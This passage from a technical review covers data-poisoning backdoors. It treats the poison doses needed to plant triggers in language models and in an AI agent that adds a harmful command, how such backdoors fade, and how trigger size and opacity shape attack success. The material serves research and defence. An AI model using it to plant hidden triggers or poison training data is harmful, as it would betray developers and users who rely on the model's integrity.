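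The formula describes the data but is probably not a law. It can't produce an ASR above 86%, although one of the fine-tuned models complied with 96% of triggered harmful requests. Souly and colleagues also warn that many other formulas would fit about as well.

For every poisoned sample in the Llama experiment, the dataset included one harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. The clean data that grew a hundredfold consisted of harmless instructions, so poisoned samples always made up half of the harmful requests. The experiment shows that adding unrelated text doesn't weaken the attack, but it didn't test what happens when refusals greatly outnumber poisoned answers.

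### How a backdoor fades under further clean training

In the Pythia runs, ASR fell slowly over at least 1,700 further updates on clean text after poisoning stopped. How fast it fell depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison, although ASR started close to 100% for every mixture. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 updates. With only three mixtures to compare, Souly and colleagues draw no general rule.

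Clean fine-tuning data can erase a backdoor more completely. When all of Llama's poisoned samples came at the beginning, training on 100,000 clean samples afterwards reduced ASR almost to zero. Putting the poison at the end worked well if there were at least 100 poisoned samples, but mixing it evenly through the data worked best. With less clean data afterwards, a backdoor learned from twenty poisoned samples at the beginning partly survived, but twenty at the end were too few to plant one. The researchers suggest that the earlier clean fine-tuning made the backdoor harder to learn, but say they have no good explanation for this.

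Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour weakens the backdoor faster. Souly and colleagues trained backdoored models on German questions with English answers, to imitate the later training that teaches a chatbot to behave well. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such examples lowered ASR below 30%, and for Pythia the same kind of training brought it close to zero. The 250-document result therefore concerns planting a backdoor during pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text, and doesn't establish that the backdoor would still work in a finished product.

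### A larger dose for a backdoor that acts

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tested whether the number or the fraction of poisoned samples matters for a more demanding behaviour. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, as an agent that carries out tasks by issuing commands to other software. Their backdoor makes the agent add a harmful command to the legitimate one when the date in its instructions falls in a chosen year. The benign training examples were the same conversations with an earlier year and no extra command.

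In 161 training runs, the researchers varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of benign examples from 795 to 3,181. They counted the backdoor as installed if the attack success rate reached 90%. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that rate, even when poisoned examples made up about 49% of the data. Successful runs became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples.

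Pallakonda and colleagues also grouped their runs by poisoned fraction and reported no steady trend, although their figures show more of a trend than this suggests.

| Poisoned share of the data | Runs | Backdoor installed |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 18 | 0 (0%) |
| 15–25% | 29 | 2 (7%) |
| 25–35% | 48 | 22 (46%) |
| 35–45% | 17 | 6 (35%) |
| 45–55% | 25 | 12 (48%) |
| 55–65% | 20 | 17 (85%) |
| 65–100% | 4 | 4 (100%) |

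Backdoor installation becomes more frequent as the poisoned fraction rises, apart from one dip that is smaller than its standard error of about 14 percentage points. This trend would appear even if only the number of poisoned examples mattered, because the runs with the highest fractions also had many poisoned examples. The failures at a fraction of 49% are much better evidence that the number matters, since a high fraction did not make up for a low number.

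Training length complicates the comparison because every run went through its data twice, so runs with less benign data had fewer updates. This could help explain why a run on a small, heavily poisoned dataset failed. It can't be the only reason, because runs with fewer than 750 poisoned examples also failed at the highest benign count, where training lasted more than twice as long.

The threshold is not sharp either. An attacker with 2,000 poisoned examples, twice the number at which installation became common, could still fail by chance. Four runs with 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 benign examples differed only in their random seed, yet they reached ASRs of 23%, 89%, 99.6% and 99.7%. Their final training errors were almost identical, so a developer could not have told the failed backdoor from the successful ones by watching the training curve.

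Benign data, by contrast, taught the agent not to act on the backdoor when the trigger was absent. When poisoned examples did not outnumber benign ones, 31 of 36 installed backdoors fired on at most 2% of untriggered prompts. When poisoned examples outnumbered benign ones, only 7 of 27 did. The typical installed backdoor fired on 94% of untriggered prompts with 795 benign examples and on 0.3% with 3,181.

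The sweep does not fully separate the ratio from the number of benign examples. At the highest benign count, poison never outnumbered benign data, so the agent had both many benign examples and a favourable ratio. Either way, the fraction affects behaviour on ordinary inputs, even if it has little influence on whether the backdoor installs. The benign conversations work like negative samples, which contain something resembling the trigger but keep the correct response, because an earlier year looks much like the chosen year.

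### A theory of how clean performance falls with the poisoning rate

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, approach the trade-off from the clean side. They ask how much worse a model predicts ordinary text when a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its training tokens is poisoned. Their measure is the relative rise in perplexity on clean text compared with a matched unpoisoned model:

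$$\Delta(\varepsilon) = \frac{P_{\text{poisoned}}(\varepsilon)}{P_{\text{clean}}} - 1.$$

In experiments on language models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters, the damage $\Delta$ roughly followed a power law in the poisoning rate, $C\varepsilon^a$. The exponent $a$ determines how much an attacker gains by using less poison. Cutting the rate to a hundredth reduces the damage ten thousandfold if $a=2$, a hundredfold if $a=1$ and only tenfold if $a=1/2$. The measured $a$ was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and during training.

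A simple argument gives $a=2$. Suppose a model has one parameter $\theta$, its clean loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}h\theta^2$, and its loss on the poison has a constant slope $g$. For small $\varepsilon$, the combined loss is lowest at approximately $\theta = -\varepsilon g/h$, which raises the clean loss by $\varepsilon^2 g^2/(2h)$. The parameter moves in proportion to $\varepsilon$, but the clean loss is flat at its minimum, so a small movement raises it very little. Halder and colleagues prove the same result for any number of parameters, provided that the losses are smooth and the clean solution is a well-defined minimum. If the exponent is instead something like 1.4, at least one of these assumptions must fail.

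Their candidate is data in which rare samples carry much of the information. They model this with a linear regression that has $P$ unknown weights and $D$ training samples, where each sample carries information about one randomly chosen weight. The strength $U$ of a clean sample exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-q}$, so a smaller $q$ means more very strong samples. The learner caps the influence of any one sample at $\tau$. Each poisoned sample also affects one randomly chosen weight, and its answer is wrong by an amount proportional to $\tau$.

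A lower cap limits the harm each poisoned sample can do, but discards more information from the strongest clean samples. In the theory, the cap that minimises the total damage depends on the number of samples per weight.

If the number of samples per weight stays limited while $\varepsilon$ becomes very small, most weights receive no poison. The few that do have too little clean data to outvote it. Each of those weights is wrong by an amount proportional to $\tau$, which contributes a squared error proportional to $\tau^2$, and the share of affected weights is proportional to $\varepsilon$. The total damage is

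$$K\tau^{-q} + C\varepsilon\tau^2,$$

where the first term is the cost of discarding clean information. Setting the derivative with respect to $\tau$ to zero gives a best cap proportional to $\varepsilon^{-1/(q+2)}$. The damage at that cap is proportional to $\varepsilon^{q/(q+2)}$.

If clean data are so plentiful that every weight receives a large number of samples, every weight also receives some poison, but the clean samples dilute it. Each weight then shifts by only about $\varepsilon\tau$, and the damage is proportional to

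$$\big(A\tau^{-(q-1)} + B\varepsilon\tau\big)^2.$$

The two terms balance when $\tau$ is proportional to $\varepsilon^{-1/q}$, which gives damage proportional to $\varepsilon^{2-2/q}$.

For $q=2$, the exponent is 1/2 when data are limited and 1 when they are plentiful. Cutting the poisoning rate a hundredfold therefore reduces clean damage tenfold when data are limited and a hundredfold when they are plentiful. Simulations of the regression reproduced both exponents and a gradual change between them. As $q$ becomes large and very strong samples disappear, the exponent for plentiful data returns to 2, which agrees with the smooth argument.

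Extending this regression result to real language models is less secure. Halder and colleagues argue that limited training time acts like the cap, because a short run doesn't finish learning the directions in which the loss changes slowly. If the unfinished clean learning shrinks with time $T$ as $T^{-b}$ and the influence of poison grows as $T^{c}$, the two effects balance at a time proportional to $\varepsilon^{-1/(b+c)}$, and the exponent is $2b/(b+c)$. This requires training to stop near that time, which they assume. They found the required kind of slow directions in one 168-million-parameter model. However, $b$ and $c$ can vary, so a fractional exponent alone is weak confirmation of the theory.

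The theory describes damage to clean performance and doesn't model attack success, so it doesn't predict a constant poison count. If $k$ of $N$ tokens are poisoned, then $\varepsilon = k/N$ and the damage is $C(k/N)^a$. If $C$ and $a$ stayed the same, the damage from a fixed $k$ would shrink as the dataset grew. Going from 12 billion to 260 billion tokens would divide the damage by about 22 for $a=1$ and by about 4.7 for $a=1/2$. These figures only illustrate the direction, because both $C$ and $a$ changed with model size in the experiments, which also used much higher poisoning rates than Souly and colleagues did.

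A small addition to the regression, which Halder and colleagues do not make, suggests when a constant count could be enough. Imagine one extra weight that matters only for triggered inputs, so clean samples never affect it. If the learner also pays a penalty $\varrho$ for large weights, $k$ poisoned samples move this weight to a fraction

$$\frac{kP/D}{\varrho + kP/D}$$

of the attacker's value. Without a penalty the fraction is 1, however many clean samples there are, because nothing in the clean data contradicts the poison. With a fixed penalty, $k$ must grow in proportion to $D$ to have the same effect. A single pass through the training data is closer to the case without a penalty, since each update changes the model by an amount that does not directly depend on how much other data the run contains. This would fit the importance of learning rate in the experiments, but it remains an analogy.

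### Do larger models need more poison or less?

The pretraining experiments changed model size and dataset size together, so two opposite effects could have cancelled out and kept the required number of poisoned samples constant. Larger models tend to learn more from each example, which would lower that number, while extra clean data might raise it slightly. Souly and colleagues suggest this possibility. The runs with half and double the usual data partly separate the effects, because they varied the amount of clean text fourfold at a fixed model size and the attack still worked, but these runs cover only the two smallest models.

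*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy et al., 2024) found that larger models learned harmful behaviour from poisoned data faster than smaller ones. This supports the idea that larger models need less poison when the data stay the same. It is less direct evidence about backdoors, because a model can learn harmful behaviour without learning to limit it to inputs that contain a trigger.

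One fine-tuning result could suggest that the number of poisoned samples needed depends on model size. When Souly and colleagues trained models to answer harmful requests after the trigger, GPT-3.5-turbo needed more poisoned samples than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reach a high ASR. A different fine-tuning method or learning rate could also explain this. The researchers could not determine the cause because OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning service.

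Differences in training recipe can easily produce a gap of this kind. Changing the learning rate alone altered the required dose for GPT-3.5-turbo by a factor of 4.5, and developers often use different learning rates for models of different sizes. The random seed also made a large difference in the Qwen3-4B runs. The pretraining study compared four model sizes in a single design, so its evidence that the dose does not rise steeply with size deserves more weight, at least for simple backdoors planted during pretraining. For fine-tuning, it is still unclear whether the required dose rises or falls with model size.

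### What sparse poison costs on clean inputs

The perplexity test used in the 72 pretraining runs is a poor measure of how much poisoning harms performance on clean inputs. It compares the text each model generates with the trigger to the text it generates without it, so a general decline in writing quality would affect both and could go unnoticed. Standard tests of knowledge and reasoning provide better evidence.

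Souly and colleagues gave eight such tests to a backdoored Pythia model that had received five fully poisoned batches and then 995 clean ones. Its scores differed from the clean model's by between −1.0 and +0.6 percentage points. The largest drop was on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning. The clean model's published score on that test differed by 1.5 points from the score the researchers got when they repeated it, so the drop is within the ordinary variation between measurements. The clean batches may also have repaired some damage before the tests.

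For Llama, fine-tuning itself lowered accuracy far more than the poison did. The original model scored 95% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. It scored 50% after fine-tuning on 1,000 samples without poison, and 75% when 100 of the 1,000 samples were poisoned. Part of the loss arose because the fine-tuned models had trouble answering in the multiple-choice format. Souly and colleagues suggest that the poisoned dataset did less harm because it was more varied, so the higher score doesn't show that backdoors improve a model. The poisoned model should be compared with one fine-tuned on clean data, because a comparison with the original model would make the backdoor seem responsible for the 20-point loss.

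Souly and colleagues also report clean accuracy, by which they mean only the share of untriggered prompts that do not activate the backdoor. For the Llama model with 100 poisoned samples, this was 100%. Near-trigger accuracy, the same share for prompts containing a phrase that resembles the trigger, was 93%. On Pythia, fully poisoned batches left clean accuracy unchanged and somewhat lowered near-trigger accuracy, which recovered during later clean training. The backdoor therefore sometimes activated on phrases resembling the trigger, which a test using only ordinary prompts would have missed.

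In the agent experiments too, training on the full set of 3,181 poisoned and 3,181 benign examples had no visible effect on ordinary work. The poisoned Qwen3-4B model issued the correct command in 88.0% of untriggered conversations, compared with 87.7% for a model fine-tuned only on the benign examples. With 1,000 test conversations, each figure has a standard error of about one point. The clear harm on ordinary inputs appeared when poisoned examples outnumbered benign ones and the agent began to issue the harmful command without the trigger. None of these experiments is evidence that lowering the fraction of poisoned samples damages clean performance.

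All of this evidence concerns behaviour that is simple to specify. Writing gibberish requires no skill, and switching to German or answering a harmful question uses abilities the model already has. Pallakonda and colleagues used a more realistic setting, but their agent had to reproduce only one fixed command. A backdoor that made the model insert a suitable flaw into whatever program the user wanted, or argue consistently for a false belief, would have to adapt to each request. Such behaviour might need more examples and interfere more with ordinary work. The agent backdoor needed at least 750 examples, compared with at most 250 for gibberish, but the two studies also differ in trigger, training stage and learning rate, so the gap can't be attributed to the harder task.

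## How the size and visibility of the trigger change both scores

An attacker who can't poison more of the training data can still make the trigger larger, more opaque or more different from its surroundings. In experiments with a fixed poisoning rate, strengthening the trigger in these ways usually raises the attack success rate (ASR) until it levels off, much as adding poison does. A stronger trigger seldom lowers clean accuracy, and in one experiment clean accuracy rose considerably.

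### Patch size

Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, stamped square patches on images and varied the patch width from 4% to 8% of the image width. They enlarged the CIFAR-10 images to 128 by 128 pixels, so the patches were about 5 to 10 pixels wide. Most of their networks were pretrained on other photographs, and the researchers froze nearly everything except the last layer. At a 1% poisoning rate, with a black patch in the bottom right corner, ResNet-152 had an ASR of about 40% with a patch width of 6% and over 90% with a width of 8%. They concluded that patch size matters more than the poisoning rate.

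*Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (Kalra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a larger trigger need not do much harm to clean performance. In behavioural cloning, a network learns to act by copying an expert's recorded decisions, here in a car-racing game with frames of 96 by 96 pixels. The attack put a red square on 5% of the frames in which the expert had accelerated, or 2.31% of all the data, so the labels stayed correct. The share of triggered frames on which the network accelerated rose with the size of the square only up to about 5 by 5 pixels. Even when the square covered the whole of each poisoned frame and hid the road, the network's score in ordinary driving stayed close to that of an unpoisoned network.

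The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because a larger patch can raise ASR only while ASR is below its ceiling. Abad and colleagues tested sizes over which ASR was still rising, whereas in the driving study it had levelled off at most sizes. Koffas, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Attacks in Various Domains*, found the same ceiling on CIFAR-10. They used false labels and squares of random colours, 4, 8 or 12 pixels wide. With 300 poisoned images, a rate of 0.6%, ASR was 100% at every size, so a larger patch could help only at the lowest number of poisoned images they tried, 25.

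Colour and position can matter as much as size. Abad and colleagues also tested GoogLeNet, which at a 0.5% poisoning rate had an ASR of about 10% with the smallest black patch and almost 90% with a white one. On Tiny ImageNet, patches in the middle worked while patches in the corners mostly had an ASR near zero, but no position was best on every dataset.

### Triggers in text, sound and graphs

Koffas and colleagues also varied trigger size in text and audio. They inserted one to four unusual words into news articles and film reviews, and ASR usually rose with the number of words. The rise was close to linear for one network, which averages its features over the whole text before classifying it, so each extra trigger word adds a similar amount to the average. In one-second recordings of spoken commands, the trigger was a high-pitched tone, and ASR rose in almost all cases as they lengthened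 it from 20 to 80 milliseconds.

Graphs were the exception. Koffas and colleagues classified molecules, represented as networks of connected nodes, and used a small group of nodes as the trigger. With 15% of the training graphs poisoned, ASR peaked at five nodes, about a third of an average molecule in that dataset, and then fell slightly but stayed above 90%. They consider the variation too small to support a general conclusion.

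In the text experiments, clean accuracy fell by at most about 0.6 points. In the image experiments, clean accuracy averaged over all trigger sizes and positions stayed within about 0.3 points of the unpoisoned score at every poisoning level.

### Opacity

*TrojanZoo* (2020), a software library and benchmark for backdoor attacks, compares eight attacks at different trigger opacities. On CIFAR-10, a plain 3-by-3-pixel patch had an ASR of 94.5% when it was opaque and 72.4% at an opacity of 0.2. The ASR of most attacks dropped sharply once opacity fell below 0.4. Enlarging the trigger from 2 by 2 to 5 by 5 pixels at an opacity of 0.2 had less effect, raising the ASR of most attacks by less than 10%.

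That comparison varied opacity over a wider range than size, so it doesn't show that opacity matters more. For a square patch, the $\ell_2$ norm of the change is roughly proportional to the patch's width times its opacity. Widening the patch from 2 to 5 pixels multiplies the norm by 2.5, and raising its opacity from 0.2 to 1 multiplies it by 5. The norm also helps explain a result on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. An opaque patch of 3 by 3 pixels had an ASR of 90.0%, while a patch of 7 by 7 pixels at an opacity of 0.2 had 11.4%, barely above guessing. The second patch covered five times as many pixels, but its norm was about half as large.

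Truong and colleagues varied the opacity of two patterns that cover the whole image, in 432 runs at class-relative poisoning rates of 5% and 10%. Higher opacity could raise ASR a great deal, and the most effective patterns were plainly visible. At full opacity, the pattern replaces the image entirely, so all triggered test images are identical and a network's ASR can only be 0% or 100%. In one setting it was 0%, which they attributed partly to noise in training.

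### Pixel brightness

The clearest evidence that a faint trigger can hurt clean accuracy comes from Wang and colleagues. They put a uniform square in the lower right corner of the image, 2 by 2 pixels on MNIST and 3 by 3 on CIFAR-10, and poisoned 5% of the data. They changed only the square's pixel value between runs, on a scale from 0 to 255. The table gives their results for ResNet.

| Pixel value | MNIST clean accuracy (%) | MNIST ASR (%) | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 ASR (%) |
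|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82 | 72 | 82 | 51 |
| 3 | 89 | 91 | 81 | 62 |
| 10 | 98 | 97 | 87 | 80 |
| 15 | 99 | 97 | 90 | 87 |
| 30 | 99 | 99 | 93 | 99 |

Both scores improved together almost everywhere. On CIFAR-10, raising the pixel value from 15 to 30 increased clean accuracy from 90% to 93% and ASR from 87% to 99%, so an attacker in that range would not have had to sacrifice one score for the other. The gain in clean accuracy is about ten times the standard error for 10,000 test images, but the table doesn't include a score for an unpoisoned network or show how much repeated runs differ.

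The MNIST results are easier to interpret because the corner of a digit image is normally black, so the trigger's pixel value equals the size of the change. At a value of 1, the trigger changes four pixels by 1/255, which nobody could see, but the network still often detected it. Clean accuracy was 82%, so at most about a fifth of the clean images from other classes could have been classified as the target class, yet 72% of triggered images were. The trigger must therefore have changed the prediction for about half the images.

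The 17-point loss of clean accuracy at that value is surprisingly large. False labels should do some harm when the network fails to detect the trigger, but Khan and Abusaqer's models lost at most 2.75 points on MNIST when 5% of the labels were random errors. Wang and colleagues assigned all their mislabeled images to one class, which may be more damaging, and they trained a different kind of model. An unstable training run could also have contributed.

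The CIFAR-10 results in the table are weaker evidence about the effect of faintness. Wang and colleagues describe the square as replacing the original pixels, so a value of 1 gives a nearly black square, not a nearly transparent one. In a corner of medium brightness, a square of value 1 changes the image slightly more than a square of value 30. If the description is exact, a larger change to the image can't explain the rise in ASR from 51% to 99%.

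### The exchange between dose and visibility

A fainter trigger usually needs more poison to reach the same ASR. Kalra and colleagues compared their red square with a patch of random noise that was the same on every poisoned frame. At 3 by 3 pixels, with 5% of the acceleration frames poisoned, the red square made the network accelerate on 96% of triggered frames and the noise patch on 80%. An unpoisoned network accelerated on 31%. The noise patch approached full control only when they poisoned 20–25% of the acceleration frames, four to five times as many.

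Koffas and colleagues found a similar pattern when they poisoned CIFAR-10 images without changing the labels. With the smallest square triggers, ASR kept rising up to 850 poisoned images, while with the largest it stopped rising by 575. Neither study set a target ASR and measured how much poisoning each trigger needed to reach it, so their results give a few points rather than a full curve of equal ASR.

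A small linear model suggests what the curve might look like. Suppose that one weight $w$ responds to the trigger, that $k$ poisoned samples contain it at strength $s$, and that the attacker's labels call for a shift of $t$ in the model's score. With squared error and a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights, training minimises $k(t - sw)^2 + \lambda w^2$. The shift that the trigger then produces is

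$$sw = t\,\frac{ks^2}{ks^2 + \lambda}.$$

The shift depends on dose and strength only through $ks^2$, so every combination with the same $ks^2$ gives the same ASR:

$$k \propto \frac{1}{s^2}.$$

Halving the trigger's strength requires four times as much poison, and cutting it to a tenth requires a hundred times as much. This rule implies that the noise patch in the driving game was roughly half as strong as the red square. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, and a deep network need not follow a square law.

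Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2021) report measurements in *Backdoor Learning Curves* that agree in direction with the model. They multiplied the poisoned samples' contribution to the training error by a factor between 0 and 1, then measured how fast the error on triggered test images fell as the factor rose from zero. It fell faster when the trigger was larger or more visible, and more slowly under strong regularisation (a large $\lambda$). At some settings, the trained model was accurate on clean images and the backdoor didn't work.

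### Whether faintness or extra poison costs clean accuracy

Moving along a curve of equal ASR changes both the trigger's strength and the amount of poison. The brightness experiment on MNIST separates the two. Every run had 5% poison and lost the same number of clean images, yet clean accuracy was 82% with the faintest trigger and 99% with the brightest. The amount of poison can't explain that difference, so some of the loss in clean accuracy must come from the trigger's faintness, unless training noise was very large.

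In the linear model, a weaker trigger needs a larger weight $w$ to produce the same shift, because $sw$ must stay constant. The larger weight magnifies any variation among clean images in the trigger's direction, so it disturbs their scores if they vary even slightly in that direction and has no such effect if they don't. At equal ASR, the disturbance depends on $s$ and not on $k$.

Raising the poisoning rate seems to reduce clean accuracy less, at least at low rates. Abad and colleagues replaced between 0.5% and 2% of the training images, and clean accuracy fell slightly as the rate rose in nearly every case. ResNet on CIFAR-10 went from 96.9% without poison to 96.7% at the lowest rate and 96.6% at the highest. In the driving game, the score stayed largely stable until more than 70% of the acceleration frames carried the red square. That figure is hard to apply to dirty-label attacks, because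 the network still learns something correct from a truthfully labelled frame when it misses the trigger.

One of the twelve combinations of network and dataset that Abad and colleagues tested, ResNet on Tiny ImageNet, lost more clean accuracy. It fell from 84.0% to 82.9% at a 0.5% poisoning rate and to 81.9% at 2%. By the square-root rule, losing 2% of the clean images should lower accuracy by only about 0.2 points. Failed triggers may explain the larger drop. Most corner patches failed on that dataset, so many of the networks had to fit up to 2,000 false labels without a trigger they could recognise, in a class with 500 genuine images. The spread between networks supports this explanation. The standard deviation rose from 0.2 points without poison to 1.0 at the highest rate, as it would if some triggers did much more damage than others. But the published scores are averages over every patch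 size, colour and position, so they don't show which triggers those were.

*TrojanZoo* kept a patch at an opacity of 0.2 and varied the fraction of training images that contained it. ASR rose steeply with the first small loss of clean accuracy and more slowly after that. The paper rescaled both scores to run from 0 to 1 and limited the loss to three percentage points, so its curves show the shape of the trade-off but not its size.

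The evidence therefore suggests that extra poison lowers clean accuracy more when the network often fails to detect the trigger. To settle the question, researchers would need to measure clean accuracy at every combination of several poisoning rates and trigger opacities.

### Why an invisible trigger can be strong, and a visible one weak

People notice contrast within a small area. A network can also add up tiny changes spread over thousands of pixels. Suppose that a trigger changes each of $d$ pixel values by $\delta$, in a fixed pattern of increases and decreases, and that each value normally varies by a standard deviation $\sigma$, independently of the rest. A weighted sum matched to the pattern moves by $d\delta$, while ordinary variation moves it by only $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. The trigger stands out by

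$$\frac{d\delta}{\sigma\sqrt{d}} = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{\delta}{\sigma}.$$

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, counting three colours per pixel, so $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55. A change to each value one-tenth as large as its normal variation would stand out by 5.5 standard deviations. Neighbouring pixels in real photographs vary together, so smooth patterns that resemble natural shading stand out less than this, and patterns that photographs rarely contain can stand out more.

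Truong and colleagues got their highest ASR on CIFAR-10, 90%, with a sine-wave pattern at an opacity of only 0.1. An opaque black square that appeared in a different place on each image reached 61% with the same network, ResNet-50. The sine wave was the same on every image, while the network had to recognise the square wherever it appeared. The sine wave may have lowered clean accuracy, which was 69% compared with 74% for the square, but the other two networks showed no such gap.

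Visible triggers can also fail. The corner patches on Tiny ImageNet were clearly visible, but networks with mostly frozen layers rarely learned them. *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (2020) reports an experiment with correct labels in which an ordinary patch stayed very weak even at a size of 32, while a patch optimised for the attack succeeded 93.7% of the time at a size of 28. A black patch in the black corner of an MNIST image works badly because it gives the network almost no change to detect.

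A trigger's effect on the network depends on how large a change it makes relative to the ordinary variation of the data, as Wang and colleagues prove for an idealised case. They also compared four attacks on CIFAR-10 and found that WaNet and two other stealthy attacks made larger relative changes than the plain patch in dimensions that normally vary little. A trigger that lies in a low-variation direction can still fail, because the network must also learn to use that direction. The pattern that did worst on CIFAR-10 was one that Truong and colleagues built from directions in which the training images vary little. At an opacity of 0.5, its ASR was 6% on NasNet and 55% on ResNet-50.

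An attacker who controls training can keep a faint trigger effective by optimising the trigger and the network together. In the *TrojanZoo* comparison, one attack that does this kept an ASR of 100% on CIFAR-10 at an opacity of 0.2, where the plain patch's ASR fell to 72.4%.

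## Why a faint trigger can interfere with the clean task

If the trigger in a dirty-label sample is too faint for the network to detect, the sample is a labelling error. A truck labelled "bird" with an undetectable trigger, or one whose trigger has been cropped out, contradicts all the correctly labelled trucks in the training data. A strong trigger removes the contradiction because the network can learn one rule for plain trucks and another for trucks with the trigger.

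If this is right, a faint trigger should reduce clean accuracy more than a strong one at the same poisoning rate, as it seemed to in the MNIST brightness experiment. Two mathematical theories support this idea but explain the loss of accuracy differently. Wang and colleagues study how much poisoned inputs overlap with clean ones. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) study how false labels disturb a simple model trained on limited data.

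### Clean and poisoned samples in the same place

Wang and colleagues consider two classes, 1 and 0, with 0 as the attacker's target. The attacker poisons each training sample with probability $\rho$, adding a fixed shift $\eta$ to the input and setting the label to 0, whatever the true class. The learner estimates the probability that an input $x$ belongs to class 1.

Let $q(x)$ be the poisoned share of the training samples at $x$. All of those samples have label 0, so the share of samples at $x$ with label 1 is

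$$f_{\text{poisoned}}(x) = \big(1 - q(x)\big)\, f_{\text{clean}}(x).$$

A flexible learner with unlimited data would converge on this value. Without any trigger, $q(x)$ equals $\rho$ everywhere. At a poisoning rate of 5%, an input that certainly belongs to class 1 would get a probability of 0.95 for that class, so the learner would still assign it to class 1. Only inputs whose true probability of class 1 lies between 0.5 and 0.526 would change class. With unlimited data, sparse label noise therefore distorts the probabilities but changes few decisions.

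A trigger of moderate strength can lower clean accuracy more than no trigger at all, because it moves the poisoned samples into a region where clean samples are rare but not absent. If the poisoned samples outnumber the clean ones there, the learner misclassifies the clean inputs. When the clean labels are unambiguous, this damage is limited because the misclassified clean samples can't outnumber the poisoned ones. With 5% poison, they make up at most 5% of all the training data, or 5.3% of the clean data.

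An ideal learner could therefore lose at most 5.3 points of clean accuracy at this rate. In the MNIST experiment, clean accuracy was 17 points lower with the faintest trigger than with the brightest, so most of that loss must have come from limited data or imperfect training.

### What the risk bounds say at a poisoning rate of 1%

Wang and colleagues measure performance by risk, the average error in the estimated probabilities. Let $r$ be the model's ordinary risk on the poisoned mixture it learns from. For squared error and similar losses, their upper bounds are

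$$r_{\text{clean}} \le \frac{r + C h}{1-\rho}, \qquad r_{\text{triggered}} \le \frac{r + C h}{\rho}.$$

Here $C$ is a constant that depends on the loss, and $h$, which measures overlap, is the probability that a clean input lies at least a quarter of the trigger's length from its class mean, measured along the trigger's direction. For two classes, $h$ is the larger of the two probabilities. If the trigger points from the target class towards the other class, the bounds also require it to be long enough.

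At a poisoning rate of 1%, the factor is $1/0.99$, or about 1.01, for clean inputs and 100 for triggered inputs. Clean inputs make up 99% of the mixture, so their average error can barely exceed the mixture's average, but the mixture's error could all fall on the 1% of inputs that are triggered. If $r$ is 0.001 and the overlap is negligible, the risk is at most 0.00101 on clean inputs and 0.1 on triggered ones.

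The factor of 100 is an upper limit, and real attacks often do far better than it implies. When Lukas and Kerschbaum put twenty poisoned images into CIFAR-10, a rate of 0.04%, the limit would have been 2,500, but the average attack success rate was 99%. The triggered images all shared a pattern that was easy to learn, so the network did not concentrate its errors on them.

The same paper gives lower bounds on the damage when clean and triggered inputs overlap. For squared error, the minimum damage is proportional to $\rho^2$ on clean inputs and $(1-\rho)^2$ on triggered ones. At a 1% poisoning rate, these factors are 0.0001 and 0.98. Where clean and triggered inputs look alike, the clean samples usually far outnumber the poisoned ones, so the model learns the clean labels. A faint trigger at a low poisoning rate is therefore much more likely to fail than to ruin clean performance.

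### How long a trigger must be

Wang and colleagues call an attack successful if it keeps both risks within a constant multiple of an unpoisoned model's risk. If the unpoisoned risk falls as $n^{-\gamma}$, where $n$ is the number of training samples, the overlap must fall at least as fast for an attack to succeed.

For Gaussian data, the chance of finding a sample far from its class mean drops very steeply with distance. If the data have variance $v$ along the trigger's direction, the overlap is at most of order $e^{-\|\eta\|^2/(32v)}$. This is as small as $n^{-\gamma}$ once

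$$\|\eta\|^2 \ge 32\, v\,\gamma \ln n.$$

Wang and colleagues also prove that the attack fails if $\|\eta\|^2$ stays below some smaller multiple of $\ln n$. The required trigger length therefore grows as $\sqrt{\ln n}$, so going from 50,000 training samples to a million raises it by only 13%.

The constant 32 comes from a convenient but loose inequality. With $\gamma = 1/2$ and 50,000 samples, the formula gives a trigger length of about 13 standard deviations, but a much shorter trigger would already separate the two groups almost completely.

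More data requires a longer trigger because the unpoisoned model keeps improving as data is added, while the overlap left by a fixed trigger stays the same. However small that overlap is, it eventually exceeds any constant multiple of the unpoisoned model's risk. An attack that is "unsuccessful" in this sense could still have a very high ASR and an undetectable effect on clean accuracy.

### The best direction for a fixed length

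The threshold depends on the variance along the trigger's direction, so a trigger of a given length works best in the direction where the clean data vary least. Wang and colleagues tested this with two-dimensional synthetic data. Class 1 was centred at −3 on the horizontal axis and class 0, the target, at +3. The variance was 3 horizontally and 0.5 vertically, so a trigger of length 3 moves a sample by 1.7 standard deviations horizontally or 4.2 vertically.

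The experiment used 100 training samples, 20% of them poisoned, and a method that predicts each input's label from a weighted average of nearby training labels. It tested triggers of length 1, 3 and 5 at five angles, with each run repeated twenty times. Longer triggers lowered the error on both clean and triggered inputs. The error on triggered inputs varied greatly with the angle and was lowest for vertical triggers.

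Clean error varied less, but it was larger when the trigger pointed from the target class towards the other class. A trigger of length 5 in that direction moves target-class samples from around +3 to around −2, close to the centre of class 1. These samples are still labelled 0, which directly conflicts with the labels of the clean data there.

This experiment can't show that low variance is what matters, because the vertical direction was both the direction of least variance and the only one tested at a right angle to the difference between the classes. Testing on data with more dimensions could separate these two explanations.

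### Directions that clean data never use

Sometimes the clean data don't vary in some direction. The corner of an MNIST image, for instance, is nearly always black. If the data lie on a flat sheet, even a tiny shift off it puts the poisoned samples where no clean sample can be. Wang and colleagues prove that a trigger of any nonzero length then succeeds. The overlap term is zero, so the risks on clean and triggered inputs both fall as fast as the unpoisoned risk.

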